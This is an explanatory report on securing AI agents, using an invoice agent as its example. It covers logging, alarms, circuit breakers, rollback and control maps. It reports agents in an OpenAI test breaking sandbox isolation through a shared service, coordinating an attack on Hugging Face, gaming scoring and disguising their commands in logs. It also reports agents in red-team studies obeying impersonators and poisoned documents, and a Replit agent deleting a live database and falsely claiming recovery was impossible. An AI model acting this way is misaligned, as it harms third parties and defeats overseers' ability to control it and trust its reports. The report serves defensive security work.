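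In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Each agent tended to stick to its own part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the social psychology finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for testing, noticing problems and fixing them.

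This is good evidence that missing checks matter, but it doesn't prove they caused the whole gap. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. In the news task, the same three behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

Asking agents to review each other's work, even specifically for safety problems, did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent became the safety lead, with the power to change any file. In the sepsis task, these two changes together raised the team's safety score by 32 points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. The pattern was similar in the news task, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent.

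A safety lead that can change everything could do widespread damage if an attacker hijacked it, and the malicious critic in CAMEL shows what that could look like. In the accounts department, the lead could instead be allowed to stop payments but not to make them. It would regularly send test invoices through the whole chain, from email to payment proposal. The experiments didn't test a lead with such limited power, so the company would have to check that it works.

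### Isolated agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

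The agents started this themselves, without an outsider. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring system instead. One agent set up the board and asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. Another agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

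These numbers can't be used to estimate R, because one board reached every agent that found it and OpenAI kept launching new agents during the incident. Most of the agents never used the board.

The isolation failed because the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, where agents could leave traces that other agents could read. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that heavy use by agents had already made this service unavailable on 4 July. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages in the service, which the sandboxes still shared.

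Analysts should therefore include every shared component, whatever its purpose, when they draw the arrows for a blast radius. For the invoice agent, that could be a shared folder, a calendar or the comment field in a ledger entry.

Small changes can also create links between agents or make agents use existing links more. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, reports that agents contacted each other much more often after one line was added to their standing instructions saying that they had been trained to collaborate when helpful. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. A company should review such lines as carefully as new permissions.

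The incident is weaker evidence about how often office agents would behave this way, because the agents involved were taking a hacking test without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions can make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test.

### What a signed message proves

Like a signature on the Amazon Q update, a signature on a message between agents proves who sent the content but not that it is safe. Two cases in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) show where signatures help and where they don't. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual computers.

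In one case, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by copying the owner's display name. In their existing conversation, Ash noticed that the account's user ID didn't match the owner's and refused to obey. But when the researcher opened a new private conversation under the same name, Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory and configuration files. Verifying the sender's identity cryptographically instead of by display name would have prevented this.

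In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher later added harmful rules to the document. Ash followed them, removed people from the server and shared the link with other agents. Ash did send the messages containing the link, so a signature on them would have been valid, but it would have covered only the link and not the document's text, which the researcher could change at any time.

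In ACIArena's terms, signatures block changes to messages in transit, but they don't stop an agent that has read malicious text or one whose role description an attacker has altered. Signatures also make a cascade easier to trace, because an agent can't later deny what it sent.

The company can limit false or malicious content by keeping free text out of these messages too, and by having ordinary code on the receiving side check each field against the ledger.

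Agents can also use the links between them to warn each other. Shapira and colleagues describe one agent that warned another that it was complying with what looked like a manipulative request, and the two then agreed on a safety policy. This is a single anecdote, but it is a reason to restrict messages between agents rather than ban them all.

### Loops, budgets and circuit breakers

The same researchers tried to trap agents in endless activity. Someone asked Ash to check for changed files until nothing was changing, and it stopped after a few minutes. Then a researcher who didn't own the agents told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and another question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

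This loop used fewer tokens in total than CaMeL used on a single task in *CapLite*'s comparison. The bigger problem is that nothing would have ended it. It averaged under 300 tokens an hour, far too few to trigger a limit on hourly use. Capping the total tokens or giving the task an expiry date would have stopped it.

Retries can multiply when agents call other agents. Suppose a manager agent calls a specialist agent, which calls a helper agent, which queries the ledger, and each makes up to three attempts when a call fails. One request to the manager can then lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ledger queries when the ledger is already failing. Retrying at only one level reduces the maximum to three.

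A shared budget limits both problems. The harness gives each task a budget, such as 100 tool calls, and an agent that delegates work has to give the recipient part of its own remaining budget. Separate limits for each agent are much weaker, because 20 agents with 100 calls each can make 2,000. The harness can also count how many agents a message has passed through and refuse it if the count exceeds three. The harness has to store this count with anything an agent writes to shared memory, or the count will restart from zero when another agent reads the entry.

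A circuit breaker cuts a link after repeated faults, like the device in a fuse box that cuts the power. One between the invoice agent and the payment agent could work like this:

1. Normally, messages pass and ordinary code counts faults, such as timeouts, malformed requests and proposals that the policy check refuses.
2. After three faults in ten minutes, the breaker cuts the link. It tells the sender that the link is closed and that it shouldn't retry.
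3. If all the faults were timeouts, the breaker lets one request through after a pause. If that succeeds, it restores the link.
4. If any fault was a refusal by the policy check, the link stays closed until a person has looked at the cause.

The distinction in the last two steps matters because a slow server usually recovers by itself, but a hijacked agent doesn't. A breaker reacts only to faults that the code can recognise, so it would miss a believable false figure, and it would have missed the conversation between Ash and Flux. An attacker can also trigger a breaker on purpose to stop payments, so staff need a way to pay urgent invoices by hand.

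### Tracing a cascade across agents

Each agent's log shows only its own part of a cascade. To connect them, the harness can extend MemLineage's parent records from memory entries to messages between agents. A simplified trace might look like this:

```
id    parent    from                  to
m1    none      supplier's email      invoice agent
m2    m1        invoice agent         supplier memory
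m3    m2        supplier memory       purchasing agent
m4    m2        supplier memory       reporting agent
m5    m3        purchasing agent      payment agent
```

Suppose the payment agent's policy check refuses m5. Staff can follow its parents back to the supplier's email, then follow the links forward from that email to the reporting agent, which has read the same entry but shown no sign of trouble. Without the trace, they would probably repair the purchasing agent but not the reporting agent.

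A trace can also prevent an unnecessary shutdown. Before the nine-day experiment, Shapira and colleagues saw two agents replying to each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. A record of who started each exchange would have shown this immediately.

Reconstructing a cascade afterwards is slow and expensive. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of API credits on its investigation. It relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, although it considered those agents often unreliable. A small part of the communication between the agents under investigation was missing from the data because they had also used other channels.

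The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made some commands look different from the ones it ran, though only on a small scale. The harness should therefore record what the tools actually received, in a place that agents can't write to.

### Which links to cut first

It is tempting to start at the source and block the supplier's email. That prevents new infections from the same message but leaves the copies in circulation. For the cascade in the trace, a better order is:

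1. **Links to irreversible actions.** Staff disconnect the payment service and outgoing email, which stops most of the lasting harm even if the cascade continues.
2. **Shared stores.** They block reading from and writing to the supplier memory, because each entry can reach many agents at once. The same applies to a shared tool registry.
3. **Links from affected agents.** They use the trace to find these agents and cut off those with the most recipients first. If the trace is incomplete, they should include every agent that had access to the shared store.
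4. **The original source.** They block the supplier's address and any other route by which the text could return.

Staff should cut all of these connections at once if they can, because agents that still have one may find a way around those that were cut, as they did when OpenAI's testing resumed. Each closed connection should also return a clear refusal, since agents that get no answer may keep retrying and overload the systems still running.

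OpenAI cut several kinds of link on 20 July, the day it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. Within hours, responders had disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked outgoing network access from the sandboxes that day. The attack had ended a week earlier. A monitoring tool had flagged related activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A company can avoid such delays by deciding in advance which signs justify cutting a link and who may do it without asking.

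A company can't always disconnect the agents at both ends of a link. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If a company runs all the agents in its accounts department, it can disconnect any of them. If a supplier's agent sends the invoices, the company can close only its own end of the link, and the supplier's other customers will keep receiving the same messages until someone warns them. The two companies should therefore agree beforehand on whom to contact, and on a shared identifier that lets each find the other's messages in its own logs.

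## From alarm to recovery: logs, shutdown and undoing what the agent did

When prevention fails, staff have to find out what the agent did, stop it and repair the damage. How well they do this depends largely on choices the company made earlier, such as what its logs record and which of the agent's actions staff can undo.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). All changes to the system were supposed to be frozen, but evidently nothing in the agent's permissions enforced this.

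The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that Replit was wrong "and the rollback did work", according to LatestLY. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also said it had panicked. That explanation is text the model generated, and it deserves no more trust than the statement about the rollback.

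Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation addresses the cause, but it also changes what a rollback covers. At the time, The Stack reports, Replit said its rollback reversed database changes along with code. According to Replit's current documentation, a checkpoint rollback restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. Production data has a separate recovery tool with seven days of history by default, and a customer can switch it off. Customers need to know before an incident that a rollback alone may not restore the data they lose.

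### What a log has to contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information investigators need to find an incident's cause. Applied to the invoice agent, the main records look like this:

| Record | Example | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | Full text of an email, with sender and time of arrival | Whether outside text preceded the harmful action |
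| Model and configuration | Model version, standing instructions, tool list, settings | Whether a recent change could be the cause |
| Tool call and arguments | Propose 3,200 euros for invoice 4711, with the account number | What the agent tried to do |
| Identity | Invoice agent, acting for clerk 17, task 9032 | Whose authority it used |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under version 7 of the rules | Whether a check failed or never ran |
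| Result | Payment service accepted proposal 5530 | What changed in the other system |
| State before the action | The supplier's previous account number | What to restore |

The harness should record refused calls too, since they may be the only sign of a failed attack. It should write each call to the log before running it and add the result afterwards. If the computer crashes in between, the log shows a call without a result, and staff know to check whether the action, such as a payment, went through.

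Staff can't fill gaps in the log by running the model again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, note that even with the model's randomness turned off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. The log therefore has to keep each output and show which component produced it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of a team of agents and found that 26 ended when a content filter crashed the coordinating agent and the harness issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 26 runs, human labellers blamed a different agent.

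The log should also include the model's written reasoning, but only as a clue. Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. A record from the receiving system, such as the mailbox's list of sent messages, is much stronger evidence. If the agent reports that it sent nothing but that list includes an email, staff should rely on the list.

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, as some of OpenAI's agents did on a small scale when they disguised their commands. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore places audit logs in the harness, outside every store that the agent reads or writes. The harness can also make later changes visible by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

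hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is a function that produces a completely different value if anything in its input changes. Altering one old entry then invalidates every fingerprint after it. An attacker who controls the harness could recalculate the whole chain, so the harness should send the latest fingerprint to another system every hour or so.

Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agent incidents, gives six months as a minimum. Thirty days is too short for an agent with a memory, because a poisoned entry can sit unused for longer than that, and by then the email that planted it would be gone from the log. A complete log also contains every confidential email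 the agent has read, so the company should restrict access to it, keep tokens and passwords out of it, and redact anything shared outside the company.

### Rules, baselines and second models as alarms

A **fixed rule** raises an alarm when a stated condition holds, for example when the payment check refuses a proposal or the ledger receives a request that the harness never sent. False alarms are rare if the condition has no innocent explanation, and staff can see immediately why the alarm went off. However, somebody has to think of the condition first.

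A **statistical baseline** describes normal behaviour, such as the usual number of ledger queries per invoice. An alarm goes off when the agent departs from the baseline by more than a set amount, so it can reveal an attack that no rule describes. It will also go off when legitimate activity changes, as it does at the end of the financial year, and it can miss anything that develops slowly, such as a gradual attack or the nine-day conversation between the agents Ash and Flux.

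A **second model** checks whether the proposed call looks suspicious in context. It handles unfamiliar situations best, but the text that fooled the agent may fool it too. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, caught most disguised dangerous commands but missed most of the actions it should have stopped in ambiguous scenarios.

A reviewing model can also get in the way of ordinary work. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model called AgentDoG review every action of an agent working on 82 long engineering tasks and reject those it judged unsafe. The review markedly reduced the number of tasks completed with GPT-5.4 as the agent, but made little difference with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4's results also became erratic. When it ran each task three times, all three runs had the same outcome in only 40 of the 82 tasks. Nobody was attacking the agent, so the test doesn't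 show how many attacks the review would stop. A reviewer that alerts staff without blocking anything would interfere less with the agent but take up more of the staff's time.

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly caused by ordinary mistakes. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the faulty information or change. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an alarm led to a successful repair. An AI model did the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, developers can't rely on agents to respond to warnings, so an alarm should trigger a fixed action in ordinary code or reach a person.

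### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. An alarm catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 98,990 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the alarm seems accurate. At five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts takes about 84 hours, which is work for ten or eleven people. These reviewers would soon learn to expect false alarms.

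In general, the share of alerts that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of calls that are malicious (the base rate), s is the share of malicious calls the alarm catches, and f is the share of harmless calls it wrongly flags. Improving s from 95% to 100% adds half a true alert a day and leaves all 1,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless call in 10,500.

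The alarms measured so far fall well short of that. At the error rates in Anthropic's earlier figures for auto mode, the company would get about 400 false alerts and 8 true ones a day. The first pass of Anthropic's widened search for break-ins flagged 1.9% of the test transcripts for closer review.

A second test can cut the false alerts cheaply. For the invoice agent, ordinary code could look up whether the recipient, account number and ledger entry in a call all belong to the same supplier. Suppose this test flags 90% of malicious calls and 5% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the alarm's. If staff see only the calls that both tests flag, the numbers change as follows:

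| | True alerts | False alerts | Malicious calls missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.5 | 84 hours |
| Both tests | 8.6 | 50 | 1.4 | 5 hours |

About one alert in seven is now real, and one person can read all the alerts. The order of the tests doesn't affect these results, but if the alarm is an expensive model, running the cheap lookup first cuts the number of calls the model has to read from 100,000 a day to about 5,000.

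In exchange, the company misses about one more malicious call a day. If the ten malicious calls all belong to one attack, that hardly matters, because a single alert can expose the rest. If they are ten separate attacks, the daily chance of missing at least one rises from 40% to 79%. The company therefore still needs fixed limits on payments and recipients to cover the calls that no alarm flags.

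The gain also shrinks if the tests share their mistakes, as two models would if both flagged the same impatient supplier for pushy wording.

A company can measure the false-alarm rate, f, by running the alarm over its logged calls from last month, nearly all of which were presumably harmless. To measure s, the share of attacks the alarm catches, it has to plant attacks, and the result applies only to attacks like those.

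### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

What an alarm should trigger depends on what the agent was about to do. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state before it. If T(s, a) is the state that results from action a in state s, then a is **reversible** when there is a sequence π such that

T(T(s, a), π) = s.

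An action is **compensable** if nothing can restore the old state exactly, but a further action, such as a refund or a correction, can lead to a state the company accepts. It is **irreversible** if the old state can't be restored and no further action can lead to an acceptable one. For example, a supplier's prices can't be made secret again once a competitor has read them.

For the invoice agent, the category often depends on how much time has passed:

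| Action | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Change a memory entry | Reversible from the previous version | Compensable at best, if a payment has relied on it |
| Pay an invoice | Reversible while the proposal waits in a queue | Compensable if the recipient returns the money; irreversible if a thief has moved it |
| Email a false statement | Reversible during a ten-minute hold | Compensable with a correction, unless someone has acted on it |
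| Email confidential data | Reversible during a ten-minute hold | Irreversible |
| Delete ledger entries | Reversible while a clean backup exists | Irreversible when the last backup expires |

A delay makes an irreversible action reversible, but only if staff react before the delay ends. If staff usually need two hours to notice and cancel a bad payment, a ten-minute hold is of little use. Releasing all payments in one batch at four in the afternoon would give them most of the day to do so, and few suppliers would mind.

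Commercial undo products have the same limit. IT Brew (2026) describes a product from Rubrik, a data security company, that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

The company has to sort these actions when it designs the agent, because an undo needs preparation, such as saving the old value before the agent overwrites it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would leave the account with the wrong name, but a single call could restore the old name if the log contained it.

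Undoing an action also requires access rights, so the company needs a separate recovery account that staff can use to request refunds or correct the ledger after they revoke the agent's access. If an action is irreversible, the company can only try to prevent it, for example by requiring a policy check or a person's approval.

### The recovery sequence

Suppose an alarm at 10:20 shows that an email hijacked the invoice agent at 10:00. Staff would normally proceed in this order.

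1. **Pause the agent.** The harness refuses new tool calls and freezes the session without deleting it. A message telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because to the model it is only more text. The pause also has to cover queued calls, scheduled jobs, helper agents and any feature that restarts the agent automatically.
2. **Revoke its access.** The identity server cancels the agent's tokens and any tokens derived from them. The pause controls only the company's own harness, while revocation also stops someone who has copied a token.
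3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the frozen session, the agent's memory, its container and the logs to a place where the agent can't write. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that the manipulated input may exist only shortly before or during the run.
4. **Find the affected actions.** Starting from the call that raised the alarm, staff trace back to the email and then forward to everything the agent did after reading it. Here they find a changed memory entry, two payment proposals in the queue, one completed payment, and a statement sent to the wrong supplier.
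5. **Undo them.** Staff restore the memory entry and cancel the two proposals. They ask the bank to recall the payment. They can't undo the disclosure, so they tell the supplier whose data the agent sent.
6. **Rebuild the agent's state.** They start a new session with known good instructions, tools and memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that deleting messages from the visible conversation isn't enough: abandoned turns can remain in the session history, unfinished changes in memory, and cached text on the server that runs the model.
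7. **Restart with less authority.** At first the agent might read invoices and prepare proposals, while a clerk makes every payment. The company can restore its other powers once it has closed the route the attacker used.

In the fifth step, order matters when actions depend on each other. Suppose the agent paid an invoice and then marked it as paid in the ledger. If staff reopen the invoice before dealing with the payment, somebody may pay it again. It is safer to block further payments on that invoice first, then undo the agent's actions in reverse order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines a rollback as returning to a checkpoint and taking a compensating action, where one exists, for every outside effect since then.

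### Where the steps conflict

Switching the agent off is the quickest way to stop it, but it can destroy evidence. The model's input may exist only in the harness's working memory. Resetting the sandbox after every run is normally a good precaution, but it erases what the attacker's code left behind. Freezing the container and cutting its network connection stops most of the harm and keeps the evidence. If the harness may be compromised, staff should cut the connection from outside it, because they can't trust its pause function.

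A sudden stop can also leave work half done. If the payment goes out but the agent stops before the ledger records it, the invoice still looks unpaid. The harness should therefore refuse new calls but wait briefly for results from calls already running. Staff can then check each call without a result against the bank's records. If a running call is a bulk export of data, however, the harness should cut it off immediately.

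Revoking credentials can also interfere with recovery. According to Replit's documentation, after someone changes a database's credentials, the history from before the change may no longer be viewable. A customer who follows the usual advice to change all credentials first might then be unable to see what the agent did. If the agent is paused and nobody else has the credential, staff can export the history before changing the credential. If someone else may have it, they should change it immediately, even if that means losing access to the history.

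Restoring data can also destroy evidence. After restoring a production database with Replit's point-in-time recovery, a customer can go back to an earlier point but not forward to a later one. The restore erases everything people legitimately entered after the chosen moment, along with traces of the attack. Staff should therefore copy the damaged database before restoring it.

Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an agent whose credentials also cover the backups could damage them, so that a rollback fails or restores the compromised state. Replit limits restores to people who can edit the database. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but a company should use a separate account to recover from an attack.

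### What undo research has measured

Little research covers how to undo an agent's actions. Of 435 works on agents with persistent memory or state, *Always-On Agents* found only 27 with any form of rollback. Even fewer could reverse an external effect such as a payment.

AgentRewind is among the better tested systems. Before each decision of the model, it saves a checkpoint

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ),

where cₜ is the agent's context (everything in the model's input) and sₜ is the state of its files. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. The system restores both the context and the files, then adds the summary to the context. Zhuang and colleagues removed one part at a time to see which mattered:

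| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Full rewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring context | 65.9% |
| Rewind without the summary | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than having no rewind, because the agent then works among changes it has no record of making. Many chat products let users go back to an earlier message, and a user could easily assume this also undoes what the agent did.

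The full system gained 16 to 26 percentage points across three harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more established benchmark, it gained only about 4 points, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Rewinding didn't rescue most runs that had already failed. From the endpoints of 50 failed runs, the agent recovered in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without it.

These tests involved mistakes, not attacks. After a hijack, the agent shouldn't choose the checkpoint. A member of staff would have to write the summary, because the agent's could carry the attacker's instructions into the clean session. AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or anything else outside the agent's working folder.

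Returning to an earlier state isn't always enough, even for ordinary faults. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud systems. According to *POLAR*, it groups the agents' actions into limited transactions and keeps a list of them. It uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each transaction, and a separate undo agent reverses the rejected ones. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, but that comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ability to undo actions. SagaLLM, which *POLAR* also describes, plans a compensating action for each step when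 it first builds a workflow, then runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. A language model writes the compensating actions, so someone should check the ones that involve money before the agent starts work.

### When a restore repeats the action

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause harm. Suppose an agent transfers $500, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a model that writes its own reference number will probably write a different one the second time.

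Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's checkpoints, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 restored runs repeated an action that had already taken effect, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash deliberately and more than once.

Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. An employee could use a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, rewind the agent to the moment before it used the approval, and direct it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the receiving service checked only the approval's signature, but the service rejected them when it kept its own record of used approvals.

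This is a small experiment with one model, but the weakness isn't specific to that model. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose logging irreversible effects and having a language model compare each new call with the log after a restore, but they haven't tested this.

A simpler remedy for the invoice agent is to have ordinary code build the payment reference from the supplier and invoice number, so that every retry carries the same reference and the bank can reject the duplicate. The payment check also refuses any invoice already paid. Both protections depend on records that stay unchanged when staff restore the agent to an earlier point. If they also restore the ledger to the same point, the check no longer has any record of the payment.

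### Official guidance on incidents

Official guidance mostly lists the parts of a recovery plan without showing how to build them. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* summarises an advisory on OpenClaw and its variants from the country's Cyber Security Agency. The advisory calls for persistent logs, human approval for irreversible actions and recovery from a known good baseline after a compromise. A company can follow this advice only if it has already decided which actions are irreversible and saved a clean copy of the agent's configuration and memory.

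Ezell and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but the EU had not yet described how to do one. A company that only deploys an agent may depend on its supplier for much of the evidence. Some customers have agreements that the model's developer will store none of their data, which protects confidential emails but leaves the customer's own logs as the main record.

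The company can rehearse the whole sequence on a copy of the system. It could plant a false account number, wait for the alarm, and time how long staff take to pause the agent, find every affected action and restart it. If that takes three hours and payments leave after one, bad payments could leave before staff find them, so the company could hold payments longer or speed up its response.

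## A complete control map for one invoice agent

A control map is a table that lists, for each group of threats, what prevents an attack, what detects it, what repairs the damage and who is responsible. The map below describes the invoice agent after the company has adopted the main controls for each group. The starting design had only the 5,000-euro cap, so almost every control cell in its map would be empty.

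| Cluster | Entry point | Prevention | Detection | Recovery | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Supplier emails, attachments, ledger descriptions | A model without tools reads the email and passes on only the invoice number and amount | Code flags tool calls that don't fit the clerk's request | Discard the session and restart from the original request | Lead developer | False values in the permitted fields |
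| Tool abuse | Payment proposals, outgoing email, document tools | Payment check; statements built by code; sandbox | Alerts on refused calls | Cancel queued payments; ask the bank to recall the rest | Accounts manager | A false invoice that matches a ledger entry |
| Credential abuse | Ledger, mailbox and bank credentials | Short, narrow tokens, kept outside the model's input | Ledger requests with no matching tool call | Revoke the whole chain of tokens | Identity team lead | A valid token for a harmful request |
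| Memory poisoning | Facts saved from supplier emails | Account numbers only in a staff-controlled register; a phone call before each change | Alert when an email and the register disagree | Delete everything derived from the false entry, or restore a snapshot | Supplier records manager | A clerk who enters a false number |
| Cascades | Handover to the payment agent; shared memory | Fixed fields, checked by code; single-use payment tokens | Circuit breaker; trace across agents | Cut payment links first, then repair every agent that read the entry | Operations lead | A false value that every agent accepts |

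Other people may run the individual controls, but the owner decides whether the residual risk is acceptable and can stop the agent if it isn't. All five owners can act because one organisation controls every agent, which is the simplest setting that Reid and colleagues describe. But no owner can make the bank return money or the model's developer fix a weakness, so the accounts manager and the lead developer need contacts at those companies.

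The rows also depend on each other. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to split the cost of a team dinner. The agent picks the right tool and recipient, but a false "correction" in the text it reads changes the total, so it transfers the wrong amount. The invoice agent's reading model could make the same mistake, but the payment check in the next row would stop it.

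The residual risk in the credential row applies to signed mandates as well as tokens. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses these mandates to authorise an agent's purchases. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on the protocol, points out that the mandates protect the payment but not the reasoning that produces them.

### Following one attack through the map

Suppose the attacker uses the supplier's real mailbox to send the 1 June email that plants a false bank detail. In the starting design, the agent saves the number, and the payment agent pays two genuine invoices of 5,000 euros each into the attacker's account before the supplier complains on 22 June.

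With the completed map, the company has several chances to break this chain:

| Step | Control that could break the chain | What would defeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | Accept bank notices only from registered addresses | The attacker is using the supplier's real mailbox |
| 2. The agent reads it | The reading model has no field for account numbers | A developer adds the field for convenience |
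| 3. Memory keeps the number | A rule refuses changes to bank details | The agent saves the number in a free-text note |
| 4. The agent proposes a payment | The payment check compares the account with the register | The register contains the false number |
| 5. The payment agent acts | The payment service requires a token for the registered account | The register contains the false number |
| 6. The payment waits until the afternoon | A clerk sees a warning that the account is new | The clerk assumes a colleague has checked it |
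| 7. The bank transfers the money | The bank recalls the payment | The thief has already moved the money |

The first control fails in this attack. The next two take little effort to add, and either would probably keep the attacker's account number out of the agent's memory. But the company still has to handle genuine changes of bank, so somebody will pass the email to a clerk. If the clerk copies the new number into the register without phoning the supplier, the payment check and the payment token will both allow payment to the attacker's account, because both rely on that register.

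The phone call therefore matters more than any of the software, but a busy clerk can easily skip it. The register could block a change until a second clerk confirms the call. It could also delay the first payment to any new account by a few days, while the company writes to the supplier's postal address.

*GreyZone* (2026) tests a similar attack on a banking assistant made up of several agents. A note in an invoice is meant to redirect the payment from the real vendor to another person. In one run, the assistant chose the wrong payee and then asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. The user was then the only safeguard left. A single run doesn't show how often this happens, but the design is weak because the confirmation depended on the model following an instruction, which injected text might override. Ordinary code should ask for the confirmation instead.

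### What layers achieve, and what shared mistakes cost

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much a second layer can add. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, prevention stops 90%, and a monitor catches 80% of the rest before any money leaves. Each successful attack costs 10,000 euros, as in the example above, and the company recovers 60% of the money.

If the monitor is a language model that shares the agent's mistakes, it might catch only 30% of the attacks that reach it.

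| | Monitor catches 80% | Monitor catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that pass prevention | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that also pass the monitor | 20 | 70 |
| Money taken | 200,000 euros | 700,000 euros |
| Money recovered | 120,000 euros | 420,000 euros |
| Final loss | 80,000 euros | 280,000 euros |

In general,

loss = N(1 − p)(1 − d) × v × (1 − r),

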